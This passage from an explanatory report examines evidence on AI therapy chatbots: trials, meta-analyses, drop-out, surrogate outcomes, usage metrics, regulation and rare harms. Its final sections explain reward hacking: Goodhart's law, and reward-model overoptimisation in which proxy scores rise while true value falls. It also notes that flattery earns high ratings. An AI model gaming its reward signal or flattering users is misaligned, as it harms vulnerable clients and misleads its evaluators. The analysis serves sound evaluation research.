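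ChatMind therefore looks fairly effective compared with no treatment, but hardly better than ChatGPT. However, the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good. The confidence interval for their difference runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's.

| System | Comparison | Measured after | Extra fall in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 8 weeks | 3.7 |
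| ChatMind | No intervention | 3 weeks | 2.7 |
| Kai | Waiting list | 12 weeks | 1.9 |
| Mindsurf | Delayed access | 6 months | about 1.5 |
| Kai | Group therapy | 12 weeks | 0.7 |
| Limbic Care | CBT workbook | 6 weeks | 0.2 |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | 3 weeks | 0.2 |

Different people took part in each trial, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The Therabot figure covers only people with depression, who had more room to improve than the students in the Kai trial. Even so, the four largest effects all come from trials where the comparison group got nothing.

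An active comparison treatment also has to be effective. Kai outperformed group therapy on anxiety by 2.1 points, but in this trial group therapy did no better for anxiety than the waiting list. The result therefore doesn't show that Kai is better than an effective human treatment for anxiety.

Chatbots don't always outperform an inactive comparison either. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents either a maternal health chatbot or monthly children's books. After a year, PHQ-9 scores differed by 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.6 against it. This shows that access to a friendly, knowledgeable chatbot isn't enough by itself to lower distress. However, the chatbot was a health information service and participants didn't have to be distressed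 to join, so the trial is weak evidence about therapy for depressed clients.

### What the combined trials show

Meta-analyses pool trials to get a more precise estimate, usually expressed in standard deviations because the trials use different questionnaires. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the most relevant recent one, which covers 20 randomised trials of generative systems. The systems reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41), or about one point on the PHQ-9, but a more cautious calculation widened the interval to include zero. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 standard deviations and not significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

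Other meta-analyses look more favourable, at least for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials of CBT chatbots and found a reduction in depression of 0.40 but practically no effect on anxiety (0.03). *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, which covers university students, reports 0.41 for depression and 0.44 for anxiety.

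The student figures come from only three and four comparisons, all against inactive or low-intensity alternatives. The same reviewers found just two trials that used another conversational program as the comparison. The pooled result for depression slightly favoured the comparison program, but the interval (from 0.58 in favour of the tested chatbot to 0.91 against) is too wide to show whether the programs differed or which worked better. The review of generative systems similarly found that users felt no stronger a bond with them than with other conversational programs.

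AI systems probably reduce depressive symptoms a little for people who would otherwise get nothing, but the evidence on anxiety is inconsistent. We do not yet know whether a specialised therapy system helps more than a good workbook or a general chatbot.

### Blinding, drop-out and changing models

Participants in a trial of Therabot know whether they are talking to the chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. Because the same participants fill in the questionnaire, their hopes for the chatbot or gratitude towards the researchers can affect the result.

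Angelucci and colleagues checked in several ways whether participants were reporting benefits to please the researchers. They told a random subset of participants what the study was meant to show, and this did not increase the apparent benefits. Effects were also no larger among women who tended to give socially desirable answers. These results make a wish to please the researchers an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a placebo effect, in which people really feel better because they expect to.

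Researchers can also vary what people expect. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 263 adults written feedback on their therapy exercises, either from a human or from an AI system whose feedback a psychologist checked. They told some participants the truth about who had written the feedback and misled others. If people do better when they believe a human wrote the feedback, regardless of who did, then belief accounts for part of the benefit. This method suits written feedback, but deceiving a client about a therapist for eight weeks would be much harder and more ethically doubtful.

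Drop-out can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose 60 of 100 people given an app improve by five points and complete the final questionnaire, while the other 40 don't improve and leave. In the comparison group, all 100 improve by three points and stay. The app seems to have a two-point advantage among people who finished, but the average improvement across everyone assigned to it is three points, the same as in the comparison group.

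Researchers try to analyse all participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. They still have to estimate the missing scores of people who dropped out, and the estimates depend on assumptions about why those people left. In the Kai trial, only 64% of students completed the three-month follow-up. In Kuta's trial, the drop-out rate is unclear. According to a table, 66% of the ChatMind group dropped out, but according to the text, 64% of that group completed the final survey. If the table is right, the group's final scores came from only 15 people.

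Angelucci and colleagues had final surveys from 82% of their participants, with no sign that one group dropped out more than the other. Their weekly mood messages were less complete, and the Mindsurf group's response rate was nine percentage points lower. To allow for this difference, they calculated Lee bounds. This method removes enough of the happiest respondents from the group that replied more to equalise the response rates, then repeats the calculation removing the unhappiest instead, and reports the range between the two results. It assumes that access to the app didn't make some people more likely to reply and others less likely.

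A further problem is that software, unlike a pill, can change during a trial. Participants in Kuta's ChatGPT group started each period with GPT-4o but moved to the smaller GPT-4o-mini after reaching a message limit. The result therefore applies to a mixture of two models, both of which are now old.

Readers often can't tell which model a study tested. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* cites a review of 137 studies, 99.3% of which tested closed models without giving enough information to identify the version. Researchers can partly fix this by freezing the model for the length of a trial, or at least recording every change. But the company will probably have replaced the model by the time a trial with a year of follow-up is published. Someone then has to judge whether the result still applies, perhaps by checking that the new version behaves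 the same way in the same conversations, and repeat the trial if not.

### When an early score can stand for a lasting benefit

Most of these trials ended within three months. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 chatbot trials in which benefits peaked at about eight weeks and no substantial effect remained three months after treatment. An older meta-analysis, *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, found that effects on depression shrank from 0.29 standard deviations in the short term to 0.16 in the long term, and effects on anxiety from 0.29 to 0.08. Most of the effects of Mindsurf and Kai on depression and anxiety, however, were still present at the last follow-up.

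Long trials are expensive, and a waiting list makes them awkward because people can't be left waiting for years. Researchers would therefore like to use the eight-week score as a surrogate outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice worked out what would justify this. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, the surrogate has to predict the later outcome, and the treatment must tell us nothing more about the later outcome once we know the surrogate:

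P(later outcome | early score, treatment) = P(later outcome | early score)

For Marta, this means that if she scores 9 at eight weeks, her chance of being well in two years is the same whether or not she used a chatbot to get there. This condition is hard to meet. A chatbot that taught her to sleep better might meet it, but one that cheered her up only while she kept talking to it probably wouldn't.

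A good correlation between early scores and later health isn't enough, as an invented trial with 100 people in each group shows.

| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Low depression score at eight weeks | 40 | 60 |
| Of these, well after two years | 30 (75%) | 36 (60%) |
| High depression score at eight weeks | 60 | 40 |
| Of these, well after two years | 18 (30%) | 6 (15%) |
| Everyone well after two years | 48 | 42 |

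The chatbot raises the number of people with low scores from 40 to 60. In both groups, people with low scores are much more likely to be well later. But the chatbot leaves fewer people well after two years. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. It happens here because the chatbot harms people in ways the eight-week score doesn't measure, perhaps by taking the place of evenings with friends, so people who used it have worse prospects than people with the same score who didn't.

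An evaluator who stopped at eight weeks would see nothing wrong. Using the recovery rates from the group without the chatbot, they would forecast that 57 people would be well after two years (0.75 × 60 + 0.30 × 40), but the true number is 42.

The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues proposed the surrogate index, a method that makes such forecasts safer by combining several early outcomes, such as depression, sleep, work and contact with friends. Researchers use records from earlier clients to build a formula that predicts health after two years from these outcomes. They then apply the formula to everyone in the new trial and compare the average prediction in each group. If people who see less of their friends at eight weeks tend to relapse, the index can pick up some of the harm that the depression score missed.

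Predicting a later outcome from early ones works only if the early outcomes capture every way the treatment affects the later one, and if the formula from earlier clients also holds for new ones. Both assumptions are questionable for chatbots. Records from human therapy can't show what happens to people who come to depend on a chatbot, because those clients weren't using one.

The best remedy is to follow at least some trials for long enough to check the forecasts. In the Mindsurf trial, the mental health benefits mostly persisted even though use fell from 82% of the group in the first week to 10% in the last. Someone looking only at the usage figures might have wrongly concluded that the app had failed. Half of the Mindsurf group were also randomly assigned to keep full access for six months, while the others lost it after three. Longer access increased use by 39% but brought no additional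 benefit. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the women had learned habits early on and kept them up without the app. That would explain why the early scores were a good guide to later outcomes in this trial, but the same may not hold for a chatbot that works mainly by keeping people company.

### What an average can hide

A trial's average can hide large differences between clients. If the effects differ, this may change how widely the final scores spread.

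The test compares the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of scores in the two groups. If D is the effect of treatment on a client and Y(0) is the score without it, then:

variance with treatment = variance without treatment + variance of D + 2 × covariance of Y(0) and D

If the treatment has the same effect on everyone, the last two terms are zero and the ratio of the variances is 1. If instead half the clients gain eight points and half lose two, the effects have a standard deviation of 5. When scores without treatment also have a standard deviation of 5 and are uncorrelated with the effects, treatment raises the variance from 25 to 50, so the ratio is 2.

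In psychotherapy trials for depression, meta-analysts have generally found ratios close to 1. Some researchers take this as a sign that people differ less in how they respond to therapy than clinicians believe. The finding is at least evidence against very large differences in response that are unrelated to how ill people would otherwise have been.

But equal spread doesn't prove equal effects, because the covariance between effects and untreated scores can cancel the variance that unequal effects add. In the example, the ratio is exactly 1 if their correlation is −0.5, meaning that clients who would have scored worst without treatment tend to gain most. This is quite plausible, since they have the most room to improve. The treatment would still be making half the clients worse, and the test would not detect it. If both groups have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation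 of the effects can be anything from 0 to 10 points.

The test also needs large samples. If effects had a standard deviation of 2 and were unrelated to untreated scores, the ratio would be 29/25, or 1.16, but with 100 people per group, chance alone will often produce ratios between about 0.7 and 1.5.

The standard deviations in the Kai trial show another difficulty.

| Outcome | Variance ratio before treatment | Variance ratio after 12 weeks |
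|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Depression | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Well-being | 1.75 | 1.88 |

(Kai compared with the waiting list.)

The final ratio of 1.88 for well-being is weak evidence that Kai helped some students far more than others, because the ratio was already 1.75 before anybody had used Kai. With more than 300 students in each group, random assignment should usually produce a starting ratio between about 0.8 and 1.24, at least if scores are roughly normally distributed. A starting ratio of 1.75 is very hard to explain by chance, so the groups may have been less comparable than they should have been, even though their average scores were similar.

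The anxiety ratio fell, which means that scores became less spread out with Kai than on the waiting list. This could be because the most anxious students benefited most, or because many students were already near the bottom of the scale.

A more direct approach is to name a group in advance and compare the treatment's effect inside and outside it. Shoshani and colleagues report that lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others and improved more. People who start out worse often improve more even without treatment, so establishing that lonely students benefit more requires comparing them with equally lonely students on the waiting list. This comparison still gives only an average for lonely students. To estimate the effect on an individual client, an evaluator would need to measure that client repeatedly, as in single-person trials.

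Individual differences also make it harder to judge whether an average effect is large enough to matter. Kuta notes that ChatMind's effect of 2.7 points was below the 3.3 points often treated as the smallest change that matters to a patient. But that threshold applies to one person's change. An average of 2.7 could mean that nobody noticed a difference, or that a third of the clients gained eight points and the rest gained nothing.

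### What regulators have asked for

On 6 November 2025, the digital health advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, none of which the FDA had yet authorised. The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then versions sold without a prescription or used to treat children. For each, the FDA wanted advice on the risks, the evidence a company should provide before selling the device, and how to monitor it afterwards. The meeting raised the right questions about trials, but it didn't set a standard that companies must meet, because the committee's advice doesn't bind the FDA.

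In 2024 the FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription depression app that isn't a generative chatbot, after a trial that compared it with a sham app. A sham is a demanding comparison because it gives both groups something to do and similar expectations. Designing one for a chatbot is harder because even an ordinary conversation may help, as the results from Kuta's ChatGPT group suggest.

The FDA also partly addresses the problem of changing models. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a company can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to an AI device and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This is easiest when a change has a measurable effect on accuracy, as in a retinal system. For a therapy chatbot, somebody still has to decide which test would show that a new model helps clients as much as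 the old one did.

A month after the committee met, the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot covering digital devices for several chronic conditions, including behavioural health conditions. It may let selected companies supply devices before full authorisation while they collect data on how patients do. The pilot is linked to a Medicare programme that ties some payments to improvement measured by questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 for depression. Data from ordinary patients would help show whether trial results hold in practice. Without a comparison group, though, the data would not separate the effect of a device from the improvement that occurs without treatment, as it did in the waiting-list group of the Therabot trial.

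Germany has gone further in writing requirements into law. Doctors there can prescribe approved health apps, and public insurers pay for them. A manufacturer has to show a positive effect on care in a comparative study, though it can get a provisional listing while it gathers the evidence. The comparison group may be people who don't use the app. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* pooled 17 studies of such apps with 3,869 participants and found that depression fell by 0.49 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups. In four studies with later follow-up, the effect was 0.35.

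Those results are good, and better than the average for generative chatbots. But the reviewers rated the certainty of the main finding as very low, mostly because participants knew which treatment they were getting, rated their own symptoms and often dropped out. Germany legally requires a comparative study, which has led to more trials there, but they have the same weaknesses as the trials of Therabot and Kai.

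## Observation of systems in everyday use

Trials of AI therapy usually follow a few hundred people for a few weeks. A company that has released a system can observe all its users for as long as they keep using it, and may notice harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial to detect. But users are not randomly assigned to the system, and the company's records mostly show what people do in the app, which is a poor measure of how well they are doing.

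### What the company can see

| Signal | What it might indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | People find the conversations helpful | They may be lonely or dependent, or have left the app open |
| Return visits | The last visit was worth repeating | People in great need may return to a poor service, and people who stop may be better |
| Ratings of a conversation | The conversation was useful | Flattery earns high ratings, and many people don't rate |
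| Stated satisfaction | People value the app as a whole | Surveys mostly reach those who stayed |
| Follow-up questionnaires | Symptoms or daily life have changed | Most people may not answer, and many would have improved anyway |
| Reports of harm | The system did something dangerous | Many harms go unreported, and some would have happened without the system |

Suppose Marta stops opening the app in week five because she now sleeps well, and Colin stops the same week because he is tired of its breathing exercises. The company's records look the same for both. If the company treats both as failures, it will try to make the app harder for Marta to leave.

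McAlister, Jewell and Huberty (2026), in *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support*, analysed 59,602 sessions by 5,082 paying users of Mental, an app aimed at men. They work for Fit Minded, a research firm whose client was the app's maker, The Path, though they chose the questions and led the analysis.

Users came back after 92.6% of sessions, yet 30.6% of users had only one session. The first figure is a share of sessions and the second is a share of users. Someone who has 100 sessions adds 99 returns, while someone who leaves after the first adds only one departure, so a small group of frequent users can push the return rate close to 100%.

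Users also came back after about 88% of the sessions they had rated one star out of five. A developer who treated each return as approval would count most of those sessions as successes. McAlister and colleagues suggest that people may return because they need help and have little other support, and that frequent returns could also reflect over-reliance.

The average rating was 4.5 stars, but users rated only 58.3% of sessions. The true average could be anywhere from 3.0, if every unrated session deserved one star, to 4.7, if every one deserved five. Ratings become even less reliable when a company trains on them, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025.

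Satisfaction surveys leave out even more people. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* reports a survey of 205 Mental users, who each received a $20 gift card. Only users who had completed at least five sessions were eligible. In McAlister's data, nearly 60% of paying users completed fewer than five.

Time spent using an AI system is hard to measure. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied 1,284 users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs two of the four authors and has paid or funded the other two. The median user spent 2,341 minutes with Ash in four weeks, or 84 minutes a day. The median number of messages was 510, or roughly one every four and a half minutes. The researchers capped each session at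 two hours because people leave the app open, but much of the recorded time may still have been idle.

Even a perfect record of how people use a system would be a poor measure of how much it helps them. The number of days on which people used Ash accounted for only about 1% of the differences in their sleep, relationships and life satisfaction at week four, after allowing for how they were doing at the start. The number of messages they sent was not significantly linked to any of these. Van Swearingen and colleagues conclude that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. That is possible, but people may also return more regularly because their lives are becoming more orderly.

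The time of day is just as hard to interpret. About a fifth of Mental sessions began between 10 pm and 5 am. A conversation at two in the morning might calm Marta when no therapist is awake, or it might be keeping her up.

### Heavy use of ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT by combining the company's usage records with a randomised study. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the first part, which OpenAI ran on its own product. Automatic classifiers searched more than three million conversations for signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, so no person had to read them. The researchers compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random sample of its other users, and 4,076 people from the two groups answered a survey.

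Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed most of these signs. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of all conversations. An average across all users would hide the people an evaluator should worry about most. An evaluator can find these people in the records but can't tell from them whether ChatGPT has made anyone better or worse off.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised study in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days; 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

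These assignments made little difference. After the researchers allowed for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, but the advantage faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics. By the end of the month, people were on average a little less lonely but also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

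In a randomised study, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier by the end, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence and compulsive use. This is a warning for any company that treats time spent as success. The finding is observational, though, because participants chose how long to talk.

Fang and colleagues allowed for how lonely each person was at the start, so the result isn't simply due to lonely people using ChatGPT more from the first day. But it could still arise without ChatGPT doing any harm. For example, someone whose relationship ended in week two might talk to the chatbot more and also be lonelier by week four. The link was also modest, with a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and the change in how much people socialised, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.

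Some evidence suggests that distress comes before dependence on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that measured 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This average result could easily hide a small group of very heavy users whose distress and dependence make each other worse.

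The meaning of "dependence" is also uncertain. Diel and colleagues note that researchers often adapt dependence scales from ones for smartphone or internet addiction, and that nobody has checked the results against clinical assessments. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users counted as lightly to moderately dependent. With a share that high, the scale probably counts much ordinary regular use as dependence.

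To measure the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to randomise the amount of use, as the Mindsurf trial partly did when it extended access for half of its app users. A similar study of ChatGPT could pay a random half of heavy users to use it less.

### When most users never answer

In follow-up questionnaires, people at least report how they are, but few may respond. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 200 of them complete a questionnaire after eight weeks, and 140 of those (70%) have improved. The true share of all users who improved could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the other 800 did, to 94%, if all of them did.

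The gap between 14% and 94% comes entirely from the 80% of users who did not answer. Surveying more users would not narrow it if the same proportion did not answer. A developer who advertises "70% improved" assumes that the users who did not answer improved as often as those who did. If they improved half as often, the share of all users who improved would be 42%.

*Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* covers 3,237 users of a well-being app, of whom only 787 (24%) completed the follow-up. Depression and anxiety fell among those 787, but the outcomes of the other 76% are unknown. On any yes-or-no measure of improvement, the share of all 3,237 users who improved could therefore lie anywhere in a range 76 percentage points wide.

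Users who stopped responding did not necessarily do worse. Van Swearingen and colleagues point out that people may leave Ash because they are doing very badly or because they feel well and no longer need it. Their study included only people who had responded at both the start and week four, and these people used Ash more than a random sample of users did. An earlier Ash study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also required at least one follow-up response. Neither study's results could therefore be lowered by people who signed up, disliked the chatbot and left without responding again.

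Missing answers can also distort a comparison between groups. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* evaluated the chatbot Wysa with people referred for mental health care. Quality-of-life scores at 12 weeks were missing for 9 of the 30 people given the app and 3 of the 16 in the control group. With so few people, losing two or three unusual participants could change the result.

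Closing the gap is expensive but possible. In the example, the developer could pick 100 of the 800 silent users at random and phone them until nearly all had answered. Suppose it reaches 90, and 45 of them have improved. Depending on the ten it couldn't reach, between 45% and 55% of the 100 improved. If the 100 are typical of the silent users, between 50% and 58% of all users improved, with a margin of about eight points either way because the sample is small. Following up with these 100 people would reduce the uncertainty more than observing thousands of extra users.

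### Why people improve anyway

Even if every user answered every question, the answers would not show that an app works, because people also recover without help. Episodes of depression and exam periods end, and people make up with their partners.

Before-and-after comparisons also make systems look more effective than they are because of regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high or low score to be closer to average next time. People tend to download a therapy app in a bad week, when their symptom scores are higher than usual, and those scores would tend to fall even without the app.

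The size of the effect depends on how strongly two scores from the same person correlate:

expected later score = average + correlation × (first score − average)

Suppose people like Marta have an average PHQ-9 score of 10 over the year, and scores taken eight weeks apart have a correlation of 0.6. We would expect someone who signs up with a score of 16 to score 10 + 0.6 × 6, or 13.6, eight weeks later, a fall of 2.4 points without any treatment. The effect is stronger in studies that admit only people with high scores, because more of their participants are having an unusually bad week when they join.

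In the ChatGPT study, people who began with little social contact tended to gain some, and those who began with a lot tended to lose some. Phang and colleagues found the same pattern in loneliness, dependence and compulsive use, and suggest regression to the mean as a possible explanation.

Hull and colleagues, some of whom work for Slingshot AI, followed 299 adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they started using Ash. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations, or about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9 if the researchers scaled the change by the spread of starting scores. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because depressed people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by 4.2 points in eight weeks without a chatbot.

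Hull and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect natural recovery or a placebo effect, but they argue that the improvement was larger than the 16% that control groups in therapy trials typically show. Using control groups from other studies is better than having no comparison, but the result depends on which studies the researchers choose. Although people improved on average, when the researchers sorted them by how their symptoms and social lives changed, they called 57.2% non-responders.

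The gains in the later Ash study were much smaller. Life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and the number of days a week people left home rose from 4.83 to 5.10. People joined between January and June, so those in the northern hemisphere usually gave their second answer in better weather.

*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, gives similar figures for other apps. PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 3.6 points in two weeks among 4,517 users of Youper, and by more than 5 points among people who used Wysa at least twice a week. The review describes the larger gains among heavier users as a dose–response relationship. Such a pattern would appear if more treatment did more good, but also if people who were too depressed to open the app stayed depressed.

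Developers can easily reduce how much the results overstate a system's benefit by taking a short baseline, as in a single-person trial. If Marta scores 16 when she signs up and 14 a week later, before her first conversation, the evaluator should measure her progress from 14. The measured progress will still include any slow recovery that was already under way.

### Harms too rare for a trial

Suppose a chatbot triggers a severe crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 10% chance of including even one such crisis, and it would take about 30,000 users to raise that chance to 95%. Yet if a billion people used the chatbot, it would trigger a crisis in 100,000 of them. Only records of everyday use cover enough people, and they can also cover the months over which some harms build up.

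Finding no cases in a small sample is therefore weak reassurance. In Hull's study, automatic safeguards flagged 76 of 7,493 Ash sessions as possible crises, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed all of those users to appropriate help. A check of 1,200 random sessions found no crisis that the safeguards had missed. That is a good result, but the true rate could still be one miss in 400 sessions, or more than a dozen across the whole study. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts or psychosis, for whom a miss would be most dangerous.

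Diel and colleagues searched the literature on mental health harms from chatbots based on language models and included 119 articles. The conceptual articles alone named 22 types of risk, from emotional dependence to the reinforcement of delusions. It remains unclear how often these harms happen and how badly they affect people. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages and only two studied conversations with patients. The review found seven articles on "AI psychosis", the suspected role of chatbots in delusions, and six of them were purely conceptual. The review left out research on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

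In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, people donate their chatbot transcripts, and researchers link these, with consent, to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. The aim is to move from "anecdotes to denominators", so that researchers know how many people a given number of cases came from.

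Linking matters because a transcript doesn't reliably show a person's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues note that two people can write similar things while one is calm and the other highly agitated, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. Morrin and colleagues also want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs, whether they would consider contrary evidence, and how they slept that night.

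Donated conversations can show how common harm is only if people agree to donate before anything goes wrong. If they donate after a crisis, the collection will contain too many crises, and researchers won't know how many similar conversations ended harmlessly. Even early volunteers may be unrepresentative, since someone who is becoming paranoid is unlikely to hand over their conversations.

Better counts would still not show whether the chatbot caused the harm. Imagine that 100 of a chatbot's million users would have had a psychotic episode this month anyway, and that the chatbot causes another 20. Researchers would find 120 people who became ill while using it, but could not tell which cases the chatbot caused. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because people who are already becoming unwell may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. If the chatbot also prevented some crises,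 nobody would report those.

Individual cases have the same limit. Morrin and colleagues mention a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Transcripts in such a case can show that a chatbot responded dangerously, which is reason enough to fix it, but not what would have happened if it had responded well.

Companies also control most of the evidence. Transluce has published a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, but it does not cover what happened to those people afterwards. Søren Østergaard of Aarhus University, one of Morrin's co-authors, considers it too risky to let companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough (Healthcare in Europe, 2026).

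A company could learn more about whether a new version affects users' health by giving it to a random half of consenting users and comparing the two halves' health records. Morrin and colleagues suggest such experiments on how agreeable a chatbot is and how it ends a worrying conversation. Requiring consent would make the groups smaller and less typical, but Phang and colleagues argue that companies should not run experiments on users' emotional well-being without it.

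## Theory and experiments on optimising a measured signal

Ratings, return visits or questionnaire scores may track how clients fare when an evaluator first checks them, but can stop doing so once a company trains a system on them.

### Four ways a target goes wrong

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often operate together.

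In regressional Goodhart, choosing whatever scores highest also selects for error in the score. For example, developers might keep the highest-scoring of 20 chatbot versions when part of its lead is luck.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the measured signal and the outcome. Among ordinary therapists, the warmer ones may get better results. A chatbot trained to be as warm as possible might agree with everything Colin says about his wife, which no therapist in the data did. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with extrapolating a curve beyond the data, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour can change sharply.

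Causal Goodhart happens when the measure is raised in a way that doesn't improve the outcome. For example, recovering clients may keep their sleep diaries more reliably, so that diary-keeping predicts recovery. If the app then keeps reminding everyone until they fill in the diary, more diaries get filled in without anyone sleeping better.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose aims differ from those of the person who set the measure responds to it. Suppose an insurer pays a company for every client whose PHQ-9 score falls below 10. The company could recruit people whose scores start at 11, or send the final questionnaire on a Saturday morning.

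### Why a score of 3 can mean 1.5

Regressional Goodhart is simple enough to calculate. Suppose an AI judge's score for a reply is the reply's true value to the client plus an error:

score = value + error

Suppose also that value and error are independent and normally distributed around 0 with the same variance. If a reply scores 3, value and error contribute equally to that score on average, because they have the same distribution and are added together. The reply's expected value is therefore 1.5.

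Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for this case:

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error is just random disagreement between raters, the fraction is the reliability of the score. Roth and colleagues found a reliability of 0.42 for single raters, so the expected value for a score of 3 would be about 1.3.

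This is disappointing for the developer but not dangerous. A reply that scores 6 still has an expected value of 3, so a higher score always means a better reply on average. If true value falls as the score rises, something other than this kind of error must be the cause.

Rare, very large errors could be responsible. For example, a judge might score replies correctly except for 1 in 1,000, which triggers a flaw and gets a bonus of 10 to 100 points. The replies' true values have a standard deviation of 1, and those that trigger the flaw are no better or worse than the rest. A developer generates a batch of replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

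| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.1 |

A reply picked at random has an average value of 0. The judge's top choice from 100 replies is much better than that, but its top choice from 10,000 is hardly better than a random pick, because it is nearly always a reply that triggered the flaw. Testing the judge on 50 random replies would probably not have revealed the flaw.

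*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then selecting for ever higher scores eventually gives no more value than not selecting at all. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit, selecting for higher scores keeps increasing value. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models (models that predict which replies people will prefer) and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. This is encouraging, but they think errors in real systems are probably not independent of value.

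El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that for some heavy-tailed errors, higher scores among the top candidates go with lower true value. They suggest a rough limit for such cases: if the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half of candidates may be counterproductive. By the same limit, choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, far beyond any measure used in therapy.

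### Experiments that tracked two scores

To observe over-optimisation, researchers need a better measure than the one they train on, and they must keep it out of training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model as their "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

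The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. When the researchers generated many replies and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the gold score closely followed this formula:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the replies have moved from those of the original model, α is how quickly optimisation improves the replies at first, and β is how quickly the damage builds up. The gain is largest at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point gains nothing over the original model. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak gain.

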